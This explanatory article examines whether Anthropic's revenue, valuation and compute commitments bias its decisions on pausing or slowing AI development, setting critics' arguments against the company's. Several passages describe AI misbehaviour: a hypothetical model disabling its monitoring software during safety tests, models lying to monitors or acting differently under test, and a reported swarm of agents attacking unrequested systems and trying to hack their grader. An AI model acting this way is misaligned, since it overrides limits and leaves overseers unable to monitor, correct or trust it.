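# Do Financial Incentives Bias Anthropic's Judgment About When to Slow Down?

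## Anthropic's finances and the decisions about pace

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, best known for its Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, largely because they wanted to give safety more weight. It is now a frontier company, one of the few that build the most capable AI models. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine and has warned that people could lose control of it. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development.

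Anthropic has to judge when its own products have become too dangerous to build or sell. Critics argue that its revenue, valuation, investors and employee shareholdings bias that judgment toward going ahead. Anthropic and its defenders answer that commercial strength serves safety, that the company's governance limits the conflict of interest, and that critics have biases of their own.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines the purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.) There is no set formula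 for this balance, so directors must decide for themselves how much lost revenue an extra month of safety testing is worth. However, a trust whose members hold no stake in the company can elect most of the directors.

### The sums at stake

Until the listing, Anthropic raised money privately in lettered rounds. The price per share that new investors paid implied a value for the whole company, and the usual "post-money" valuation includes the cash they had just invested. Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025) covers the two rounds of 2025, in which Qatar's sovereign wealth fund was one of many large backers. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state investment fund, announced the round it co-led in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced another that May.

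| Item | Sum | Context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion raised | Valuation $61.5 billion |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion raised | Valuation $183 billion |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion raised | Valuation $380 billion |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion raised | Valuation $965 billion |
| Stock market listing, November 2026 | $81.3 billion at pricing, $93.5 billion at closing | Valuation about $1.5 trillion |
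| Private placement alongside the listing | $26.0 billion | Same price per share |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $11.56 billion in the second quarter |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | Profit of $974 million in the second quarter |
| Net loss, third quarter of 2026 | $23.3 billion | Mostly an accounting charge |
| Future spending commitments, November 2026 | $900.9 billion | $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September |

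The listing has two totals because the sale grew after pricing. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million, and Anthropic (2026) reported about $93.5 billion at the closing two days later. Roughly $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought the privately placed shares, which brought Anthropic's own proceeds to about $117.6 billion before fees. The valuation at the listing price, given in AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), is about 24 times that of March 2025. The valuation rose to about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day's trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

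Anthropic reported its third-quarter results in a 2 November amendment to its S-1, which Rijo (2026) quoted at length in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, at a much higher price than under its long ones, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss is a poor guide to the health of the business, because most of it came from convertible notes, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. These notes are debt that can turn into shares, so the company has to record a larger liability as the shares gain value. Nolan also reported that quarter-on-quarter revenue growth had slowed to about 47%, from about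 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic was not short of money even before the listing. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

The spending commitments matter most for questions of pace. An AI company must reserve data centers and chips ("compute") years before it knows how much customer demand there will be. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which draws on an amendment of 10 November, reports that about half of the total falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

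Customers have promised far less in return. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its cloud bill even if it uses little compute. The company therefore told investors in the S-1, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Amodei has acknowledged the danger of reserving too much compute. According to EconoTimes, he said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

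### What a pace decision is

A pace decision is a decision to train, release, delay, restrict or pause a model, or to ask others to do so.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 Amodei disclosed a delay in training, the long computation that produces a model. Whoever decides whether to begin a training run has to assess a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable, but someone still has to judge when a model has reached one of the policy's thresholds. One threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which roughly means that AI has begun to speed up AI research a great deal. In the November amendment that Rijo quoted, Anthropic told investors that by its internal estimates it "may imminently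 meet" this definition. Two careful people could study the same estimates and disagree about whether the company had met it.

In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, described a typical release dilemma. The company must decide whether it is satisfied that a very advanced model is safe for users and society, or whether to hold off for a couple of months and run more tests. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they cannot rule one out in every situation that millions of users will create. Anthropic warned investors that it might fail to identify which capabilities require restriction. More tests are always possible, so at some point a person has to decide that the evidence is sufficient.

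Public advocacy counts as a pace decision because a leading company's requests can change what governments and rivals do. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Two months later he proposed principles for legislation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they include a speed limit meant to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei argues that building too fast is reckless, and that not building leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. How slow is too slow therefore depends on what competitors would do with the time, which nobody knows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as a sign that Anthropic will seriously pace itself only if the rest of the industry does too.

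Financial interests can bias a judgment more easily when the answer is uncertain. An accountant who owns shares in a firm will still add up its invoices correctly, but may be too optimistic when estimating how many of them customers will never pay. Decisions about pace are much more like that estimate.

### Conflict of interest, motivated reasoning and incentive capture

People who say that money "biases" Anthropic may mean different things. A conflict of interest is a situation in which someone who must judge a question stands to gain from one answer. It can exist without biasing the person's judgment. Motivated reasoning is the habit of weighing evidence, usually without noticing, so that it favors the conclusion one wants to reach. Incentive capture is the gradual shift of an organization's decisions toward whatever its money depends on, whether or not any individual is biased.

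In a hypothetical case, an AI company has finished a model. In 200 trials of a safety test, the model switched off its monitoring software three times. A manager who owns shares in the company must choose between releasing the model on Monday and spending eight weeks finding out why it did this.

Her shares give her a conflict of interest as soon as she has to make the decision, but she may still decide well. She might examine the three failures as strictly as she would have without the shares, find that a faulty script caused them, and release the model, in which case the conflict existed but did no harm.

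Suppose instead that she asks her engineers to look for flaws in the three failed trials but never thinks to have them check the other 197. They find something odd about the setup, as engineers usually can, and she sincerely concludes that the failures do not count. This is motivated reasoning, and the sign of it is her uneven standard. If a delay had been good for her shares, she would have thought three failures were enough to justify one.

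Suppose the decision instead falls to a manager who owns no shares and weighs every trial evenly. Months ago, the company promised the model to its largest customers and rented data centers from Monday onward. It gave the testing team four people and three weeks because earlier launches had gone smoothly with the same resources. An investigation would need staff the company does not have, and a delay would break contracts, so she releases the model with a note recommending further study. Nobody misread the evidence, and each earlier choice looked sensible at the time, but the commitments had all but settled the outcome before the decision reached her. This is incentive capture, and a different manager would probably have done the same.

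Deliberate deceit is a different charge from motivated reasoning. A deceitful manager tells the board that the model is safe while believing it is dangerous, whereas a manager engaged in motivated reasoning believes what she tells the board. One can therefore suspect a sincere manager of bias without accusing her of lying. An outsider can establish a conflict of interest from a list of shareholdings, but motivated reasoning is much harder to demonstrate because outsiders see the conclusion and rarely see how it was reached.

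### What a three-month delay costs

Fixed spending commitments make waiting more expensive, and Anthropic's reported figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that the company has a new model ready and postpones its release by three months for more tests. The example rests on four assumptions:

- Without the new model, revenue stays at the third-quarter level of $17.0 billion.
- The new model would have added 20% to that in its first three months, or $3.4 billion.
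- The $70.7 billion due in the year after September falls evenly, at $17.7 billion a quarter.
- Anthropic had reserved a tenth of that capacity, worth $1.8 billion, for the new model.

The 20% and the tenth are inventions for the sake of the example. The other figures come from Anthropic's filings.

If Anthropic could cancel capacity it did not need, the delay would lose $3.4 billion in sales and save $1.8 billion in compute, for a net cost of $1.6 billion. Under fixed contracts it would save nothing on compute, so the delay would cost the full $3.4 billion, about twice as much. The quarter's revenue would then be $17.0 billion, less than the $17.7 billion due under those contracts, even before salaries. With the new model on sale, revenue would have been $20.3 billion, enough to cover the contracts.

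Other assumptions give different answers. If the whole of the recent 47% quarterly growth depended on the new release, the lost sales would come to about $8 billion. If 5% of existing business also moved to a rival during the wait, that would add another $0.8 billion. But some customers would just buy later, and Anthropic could use the spare machines for research, safety tests or its existing customers. Some commitments are also flexible. The investment firm inter.capital describes a contract with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Because the delay would last only about 90 days, that clause would hardly help unless the pause were longer.

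Anthropic could afford such a delay. Its liquidity at the end of September and the proceeds of the listing add up to about $264 billion, and the $3.4 billion of lost sales in the example is little more than 1% of that. The stronger pressure probably comes through the share price. Investors value the company at $1.5 trillion on quarterly revenue of $17 billion, so they are paying for growth that has not happened yet. A 1% fall from that valuation would cost shareholders $15 billion, over four times the lost sales. Tallarita told NPR that the stock price will react when safety decisions hurt the bottom line, and that investors will then have reason to exert pressure. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and would not give in to business or political pressure.

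Anthropic's fixed costs will also grow. If the $451.6 billion it expects to incur before the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year, or $29 billion a quarter. That is well above everything the company earned in the third quarter of 2026. A pause that its reserves can cover today would be affordable by 2029 only if revenue had kept growing or investors were willing to cover the gap.

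## The critics' argument that money bends Anthropic's judgment

Critics make both a personal and a structural argument. The personal argument is that people who gain from building AI will find reasons to keep building it. The structural argument is that competition and investors push aside any company that holds back, so its leaders' sincerity hardly matters. Many critics use both, but the two arguments call for different remedies.

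Some of the sharpest critics belong to the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and donors who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of them supported Anthropic early on. Some now accuse its leaders of breaking promises, but the argument about money does not depend on that accusation.

### The personal argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The evidence about AI's dangers is ambiguous, so deciding when to slow down takes judgment.
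2. The people who make that judgment at Anthropic gain if the company continues and lose if it stops.
3. People tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favor, usually without noticing.
4. Anthropic has no safeguard strong enough to correct for this tendency.
5. Therefore, Anthropic will probably continue past the point at which a disinterested judge with the same evidence would stop.

If the premises hold, Anthropic's assurances deserve less weight than those of an equally well-informed outsider, though few outsiders are that well informed. This conclusion does not show that AI is dangerous or that any particular release was a mistake. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation may recommend surgery to a patient who needs it, but the patient would still be wise to get a second opinion.

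Few people dispute that the evidence is ambiguous today, but it is more ambiguous for some dangers than for others. If a model helped untrained volunteers design a weapon in a controlled trial, even a large shareholder would struggle to explain the result away. There is much more room for bias about the danger that most worries the safety community, which is that future models will secretly pursue goals of their own. A model that passes a test for this may only have learned to behave as its testers want.

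The claim that Anthropic's decision-makers gain from continuing needs qualifying. They own shares, so they gain when the company grows, but an AI disaster would hurt them along with everyone else, and even a small accident could sink the share price. Safety also helps sell models. Hermle grants in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, a 2024 essay otherwise scathing about the industry's promises, that many advances in safety also make for better products, because customers want models that are predictable and follow instructions.

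Critics reply that the gains and the risks fall on different people. Suppose that a release adds $2 million to the value of a manager's shares and raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 in 10,000. An American construction worker runs about the same risk of a fatal accident each year, and a selfish manager might well accept it for $2 million. But eight billion people would run that risk, for an expected 800,000 deaths, and almost none of them own the shares. The numbers are invented, but the gap between private and public risk does not depend on them.

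The direction of the incentive also depends on who slows down. Anthropic loses sales to its rivals if it delays a model alone, but it could keep its place near the front if a law slowed everyone, and some of its opponents suspect it wants this. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes a spokesperson for the chipmaker Nvidia who described Amodei's position as lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker called Anthropic's vision "maximalist". According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Baker meant that only the company and the US government would decide who could use the most advanced AI. Amodei had already dismissed a similar accusation from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an "outrageous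 lie".

Whatever his motives, Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development was less clearly against Anthropic's interests than delaying its own models would have been. But a slower industry would still delay the growth that Anthropic's investors are paying for.

Amodei himself has argued that money distorts people's judgment about AI. In July 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the people behind $20 trillion of capital were resisting regulation because they shared the same incentives. He said they had "dollar signs in all of their eyes" and were far more financially invested in AI than he was (The Singju Post, 2025). Investors then valued Anthropic at $61 billion (Big Technology, *The Making of Dario Amodei*), a small fraction of its value at the listing. If money explained his opponents' optimism in 2025, critics can fairly ask why it would not affect his own judgment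 now.

However, Anthropic's founders already believed that safety research needed powerful models when they had much less money at stake. At OpenAI, Amodei helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He told Kantrowitz that he and his colleagues scaled up these models to study ways of making AI follow human intentions.

Critics who call the founders "moderate accelerationists" find this history damning. They say the founders sped AI up at every stage and had a safety reason each time: somebody else would build the models anyway, researchers had to build them before they could make them safe, or a slow start would lead to a more sudden jump later. This may well be motivated reasoning, but it began before the founders were rich, so their wealth cannot have caused it. Ambition, curiosity and loyalty to colleagues could explain it just as well. Money may still have made the beliefs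 harder to give up, and investors may have chosen to back founders who already held them.

### The demand for stated stopping evidence

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would sound the alarm if alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, turned out to be too hard. Critics think the company lacks a strong enough safeguard, so their most specific demand is that it say which results would convince it that alignment is too hard, who would decide, and what would happen next. They object that it has not done so, and argue that without such a statement it could always interpret the evidence favorably.

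Suppose researchers catch a model lying to the people who monitor it. The company can conclude that its tests work, and if the next model is not caught lying, that its training works too. A pessimist could take the first result as proof that the training produces models that lie, and the second as a sign that the new model lies better. None of these readings is absurd, so someone who wants to keep developing models can pick the comforting one each time.

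Probability theory limits this freedom. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is too hard for its current methods. It plans a test that a model would fail 60% of the time if alignment is too hard, and 30% of the time otherwise.

- The overall chance of a failure is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, or 36%.
- After a failure, the company should raise its estimate that alignment is too hard from 20% to 0.12 ÷ 0.36, or about 33%.
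- After a pass, it should lower the estimate to 0.08 ÷ 0.64, or 12.5%.

The average of the two new estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, is exactly the original 20%. Whatever numbers are used, this average equals the original estimate. A company that would find a pass reassuring must therefore find a failure worrying. If it expects to be reassured either way, it is not learning from the test. Outsiders can catch this only if the company has written down in advance what each result would mean.

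Such a commitment could be fairly simple. For example, the company could promise to stop training larger models, and to publish its results, if models built with its best methods still disabled their monitoring in more than 1% of trials after two attempts to fix the problem. The company could still dispute the result, but it would have to do so publicly.

Critics often quote Amodei's remark, in a July 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, that he saw "absolutely no evidence" for the proposition that there was no way to control the technology. They take it as a sign that he would never recognize such evidence. The remark is narrower in context. Kantrowitz had asked whether Amodei's desire to have an impact might lead him to discount the possibility that people cannot control AI. Amodei replied at length about the warnings he had given. He made the remark in answer when Kantrowitz pointed out that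 he was still assuming control was possible.

Amodei was therefore rejecting the claim that control is impossible, without denying that it is difficult. He said in the same answer that things went wrong with every model Anthropic released, and that he worried about safety work falling behind the technology. He also accepted that AI could endanger humanity as a whole. He used "doomers" for people who say they know that nobody can build AI safely. Many critics claim only that nobody yet knows how, and his remark does not address that claim.

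He also said he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot" if models advanced by a few years while alignment techniques stayed as they were. This partly meets the critics' demand, but it is too vague to serve as a test. Alignment techniques will always improve a little, so the condition, read literally, would never apply, and he did not say how much improvement would be enough. He added that Anthropic had become better at controlling its models and that it took quite hard stress-testing to see them misbehave. That result is ambiguous, because a critic could reply that the bad behavior is still there and has become harder to find.

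Amodei's call for slower development came a little over a year later. It counts against any critic who predicted he would always find the evidence too weak. But he was asking the whole industry to slow down, and critics want to know what would make Anthropic stop if nobody else did.

There are reasonable arguments against naming a stopping point years in advance, but they seem to support revising a stated test in public from time to time more than having no test. A test can be out of date before anyone runs it, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Engineers may also train a model to meet a published threshold without making it any safer. And scientists rarely abandon a view because of a single experiment.

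Anthropic can also point to the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but a company could satisfy those and still be wrong about whether alignment is feasible at all. Still, Anthropic does not always interpret the evidence in the way that suits it. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which was not good publicity. The statement is weaker evidence of this than it would be in another setting, because US securities law punishes companies that hide important risks from investors.

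### The structural argument

Amodei has said that he left OpenAI partly because he doubted the sincerity of its leaders. As Lichtenberg reported, he believes that safety work can succeed only if a company's leaders are trustworthy people with sincere motivations. Structural critics think that this is far from enough. Hermle gives the fullest version of their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

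1. A company needs enormous amounts of money and compute to stay at the frontier, and only large technology companies and investors can supply them.
2. These suppliers want a return, so they favor companies that will sell what they build.
3. A company that holds back for the sake of safety loses money, compute and staff to companies that do not.
4. Therefore, the companies at the frontier will behave like profit-maximizers, whatever their leaders believe.

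Hermle argues that no technology company would invest billions of dollars in a developer that might decide, for altruistic reasons, not to release what it builds. The investment would be imprudent and might even breach the company's duty to its shareholders. The company could instead fund a less scrupulous developer or build its own models. Even a developer with the best intentions must therefore act as though it cared only about profit, or lose its place to one that does.

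On this view, formal safeguards last only until they become expensive. Hermle's main example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the legal power to do this, but Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was ready to hire Altman and his staff, and he was back within days. Hermle concludes that compute and researchers are what matter in an AI company, and that both can move elsewhere. A board that defies the people who supply them may be left in charge of a company that has neither.

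Critics argue that money can bend Anthropic's judgment without anyone being greedy or dishonest. Hermle describes employees on policy teams who avoid proposals that would hurt the company because they want to protect their salaries, reputations and future influence over AI from the inside. A related legal idea, "amoral drift", is the tendency of companies with social aims to slide toward ordinary profit-seeking. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, applies this idea to OpenAI and Anthropic and suggests that their unusual governance may not be well equipped to ensure safety.

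Anthropic's own researchers described much of the mechanism in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), months before the release of ChatGPT. Under scaling laws, a model's general performance improves smoothly as developers add computing power, data and size, so they can estimate fairly well what a larger model will cost and how much better it will be overall. The researchers wrote that this takes much of the risk out of the investment. Most research projects, by contrast, need an open-ended sum for an uncertain return.

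Specific abilities are much harder to predict. The researchers asked language models to judge whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task nobody had designed them for. The largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program US courts use for this purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending more than twice as often for Black defendants as for white ones. A developer could have sold the model for months without discovering this ability or this bias.

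The decision is lopsided because a company can quantify the expected benefits before training begins, while many of the harms are still unknown. In a meeting about whether to proceed, the sales forecast will be quite precise and the safety concern will probably sound vague. The group could therefore make the wrong decision even if everyone present were unbiased.

The researchers listed other motives besides money. Large models open up new science, and they bring prestige, which helps a company recruit and a country show off. Together, these motives create strong incentives to develop and even deploy models "despite high uncertainty about the full extent of what these models are capable of". As evidence, the researchers pointed to the race that followed GPT-3. About a year after OpenAI announced it, companies in the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea announced many models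 of similar size.

The researchers expected more companies to build ever-larger models over the next few years, and to have strong motives to deploy them despite possible harm to society. This was a good forecast, and Anthropic became one of those companies. In 2022 the researchers estimated that training a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic has since committed to spend.

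The researchers thought that regulation and new forms of corporate governance could change these incentives, a qualification to their forecast that structural critics tend to leave out. They suggested that a private company might elect board members to represent civil society or academia instead of purely the profit motive.

### How much freedom a leading company has

Competition removes cautious companies only if caution sets them back far enough to lose. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same speed. It can spend three months on extra tests and still be three months ahead. If it does the same the next year, the two are level. With a lead of only one month, it would fall two months behind at the first delay. A lead therefore allows a limited amount of caution, and the company has to choose when to use it.

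Money also makes it easier to slow down, and Anthropic now has enough to cover a three-month delay many times over. Shareholders who regret investing can sell their shares, but they cannot ask Anthropic for their money back. The structural argument was stronger in July 2025, when Anthropic had raised a little under $20 billion and would soon need more. Investors still have influence through the share price, which affects how cheaply Anthropic can raise money and how easily it can keep its staff. Even that pressure would be modest if investors were willing to accept a lower price for a year or two.

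Fried and Reiter (2026) raise a legal objection to the claim that investors are in charge. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profits, then let self-appointed individuals override those investors and decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. If this is right, Anthropic's insiders have more freedom to be cautious than the executives of an ordinary company.

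Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different kinds of power. Anthropic's insiders may be able to overrule its current shareholders, but they cannot force new investors to buy shares or cloud companies to supply compute that Anthropic can no longer afford. OpenAI's board used its legal right to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but pressure from employees and investors led to his return within days. Anthropic's large reserves make a similar failure of legal control less likely for now.

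Amodei accepts much of the structural argument. He told Kantrowitz that there was "very little latitude", because one company's decision to slow down would not stop its competitors or America's geopolitical adversaries. He sees this as a reason to stay in the race, invest in safety research and warn the public, while structural critics see it as a reason not to leave the decision about slowing down to any company in the race.

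The personal argument applies here too. The belief that stopping would achieve nothing is very convenient for someone who profits from continuing. It could still be true, but Anthropic has gained much more latitude since 2025, at least financially, and an unbiased judge would want to check whether "very little latitude" still describes its position.

### What each argument predicts and recommends

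The two arguments often predict the same behavior, namely releases that an impartial judge would have delayed. Their predictions differ when either the decision-makers or the competition changes.

| Change | Prediction of the personal argument | Prediction of the structural argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without shares take over Anthropic's pace decisions | Anthropic becomes more cautious | Little changes, or Anthropic falls behind |
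| Anthropic gains a long lead over its rivals | Its leaders find new reasons to continue | Anthropic becomes more cautious |
| A law slows every frontier company equally | Leaders still read unclear evidence favorably within the limits of the law | Most of the pressure to cut corners disappears |
| Leaders with very different values run rival companies | The companies differ according to what their leaders stand to gain | The companies grow more alike over time |

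A long lead would be the most informative of these cases, because the two arguments imply opposite results. If Anthropic were far ahead, had plenty of money, and still declined to use the time for safety, its leaders could no longer blame competition. If it slowed down, the personal argument would look weaker. However, outsiders may struggle to tell how long a lead is, because the leading companies keep some of their models private.

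Under the personal argument, the remedy is better governance, so that the people who judge the risks do not profit from their conclusions. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argued that people who evaluate a model should not stand to lose huge sums if they find it unsafe. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes safety bodies inside AI companies that report directly to the board and are outside the chief executive's control. The proposal is based on independent US agencies, which lawmakers designed to work at arm's length from the president. According to the article, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the company replaced its original board. It would also help for a company to state what evidence would make it stop, because that would leave less room for interpretation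 when money is at stake.

If the structural argument is right, these reforms could work as intended and still not keep dangerous models off the market. An impartial safety body might halt one, but a rival would then sell a similar one. Hermle would therefore rather the public focus on lawmakers than on boards and voluntary policies, and he wants people to treat AI companies' policy work as ordinary corporate lobbying. Amodei agrees at least that companies should not decide alone. In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and he called for more regulation (Rogelberg, 2025).

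Regulation has weaknesses too. Regulators usually depend on companies for information about new models, so if a company's staff sincerely misread their tests, a law requiring them to publish the results may only spread the mistake. Regulators would need to run tests themselves or have independent examiners do it. National laws also apply only within one country's borders. Amodei told Kantrowitz that if alignment fell far enough behind, he would urge everyone to stop, including China, but did not expect China to listen.

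## Anthropic's argument that commercial success serves safety

Anthropic's leaders accept that the company needs a great deal of money and argue that the money serves its mission. In their view, only a company at the frontier can do the most valuable safety research and change how its rivals behave. If they are right, slowing down while rivals continue could make the world less safe, and a decision not to slow down would not necessarily be a sign of bias.

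### The steps of the argument

An early version of the argument appeared in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, "but we aren't confident it will go well". Combined with later statements by the company's leaders, the argument runs like this:

1. Many companies and countries want powerful AI, so it is coming whether or not Anthropic helps to build it.
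2. Researchers need frontier models to study the dangers of frontier models.
3. These models cost so much that only a company with large revenue and rich investors can build them.
4. A company that is both careful and successful can influence its rivals and governments.
5. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead.
6. Therefore, Anthropic should keep building and selling frontier models, and do it carefully.

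The second step relies on the fact that weak models lack many of the problems that worry researchers. Researchers can learn little about deception, for example, from a model that cannot deceive anyone. *The Checklist*, a plan for Anthropic's safety work, concludes that this work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". Too little compute or a botched training run would therefore set back safety research as well as sales.

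But researchers can learn a lot from a model that is six months behind the best one, and outside testers regularly study models they did not train. This step in the argument is a better reason to stay near the frontier than to lead it.

*Core Views* also described three possibilities: alignment might be fairly easy, hard but achievable, or practically impossible. Because signs of the worst case could be difficult to spot, Anthropic pledged always to act as though it might be in that case unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Read strictly, the pledge puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

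The software designer Andy Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, his published notes on the essay, that it never discussed anyone's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". He thought that if Anthropic expected to resist these incentives, it needed to explain at length how.

### How the race to the top works

Anthropic calls its influence on rivals the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the idea is to show that responsible practices are possible and then let something like market pressure spread them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

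His main example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media. A company that could not offer competitive jobs would attract few of these recruits, which is why money matters here.

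Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects it can mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think the company wants to hear it, and rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. This mistake would do little harm if the practice is good.

The greater drawback of commercial success is that it speeds up AI development. Amodei says that a leading company has more influence, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in pursuit of a "race to the top" on safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races.

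Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the world would face a 20% risk of an AI catastrophe without Anthropic. Anthropic's example improves safety practices everywhere, which lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Its competition also brings dangerous AI closer, and each lost year of preparation adds 3 points. The risk falls to 18% if Anthropic speeds up the field by one year, but rises to 21% if it speeds up the field by two, in which case the world would have been safer without the company. The break-even point is about 20 months. Every premise in Anthropic's argument could be true in both cases, because none of them is about how much the company accelerates everyone else.

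Amodei says Anthropic's record supports the strategy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of his examples, a four-month delay in releasing a model called Mythos. Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but they do not show whether rivals gained more in safety than in speed.

A successful company can use its influence on governments to make laws stronger or to make them more convenient for itself, and only the first supports Anthropic's argument. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments legal authority to block dangerous deployments, which would take some decisions about pace away from the company. But a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked in 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November Amodei wrote that a federal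 law should primarily be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

### What Anthropic says about slowing down

When an open letter proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. He said in September 2026 that nobody at the time could say how they would use the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would be valuable.

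Anthropic's public position began to shift before that essay. On 4 June 2026 it published "When AI Builds Itself", by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute. They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, they argued that the world should be able to slow or briefly halt frontier development while alignment research and institutions catch up.

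The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* described Clark and Favaro's proposal as a request that the industry agree on a way to slow down before it needs one. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Any slowdown would have to be verifiable, because a company that slowed down on trust could be overtaken by one that only pretended to.

In July, employees across the industry made a similar request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). A copy of the signature list has 1,134 entries, some anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

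Amodei gave two reasons for joining the call in September. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply around the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only one of them on its own. It would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By late November, the evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

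The evaluators are directly relevant to the worry about bias because they can examine the evidence before the company has settled on an interpretation and can tell outsiders whether a promised slowdown is real. However, Amodei described their job as checking and reporting, so Anthropic would apparently still decide how fast to proceed.

The other two steps require others to cooperate. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

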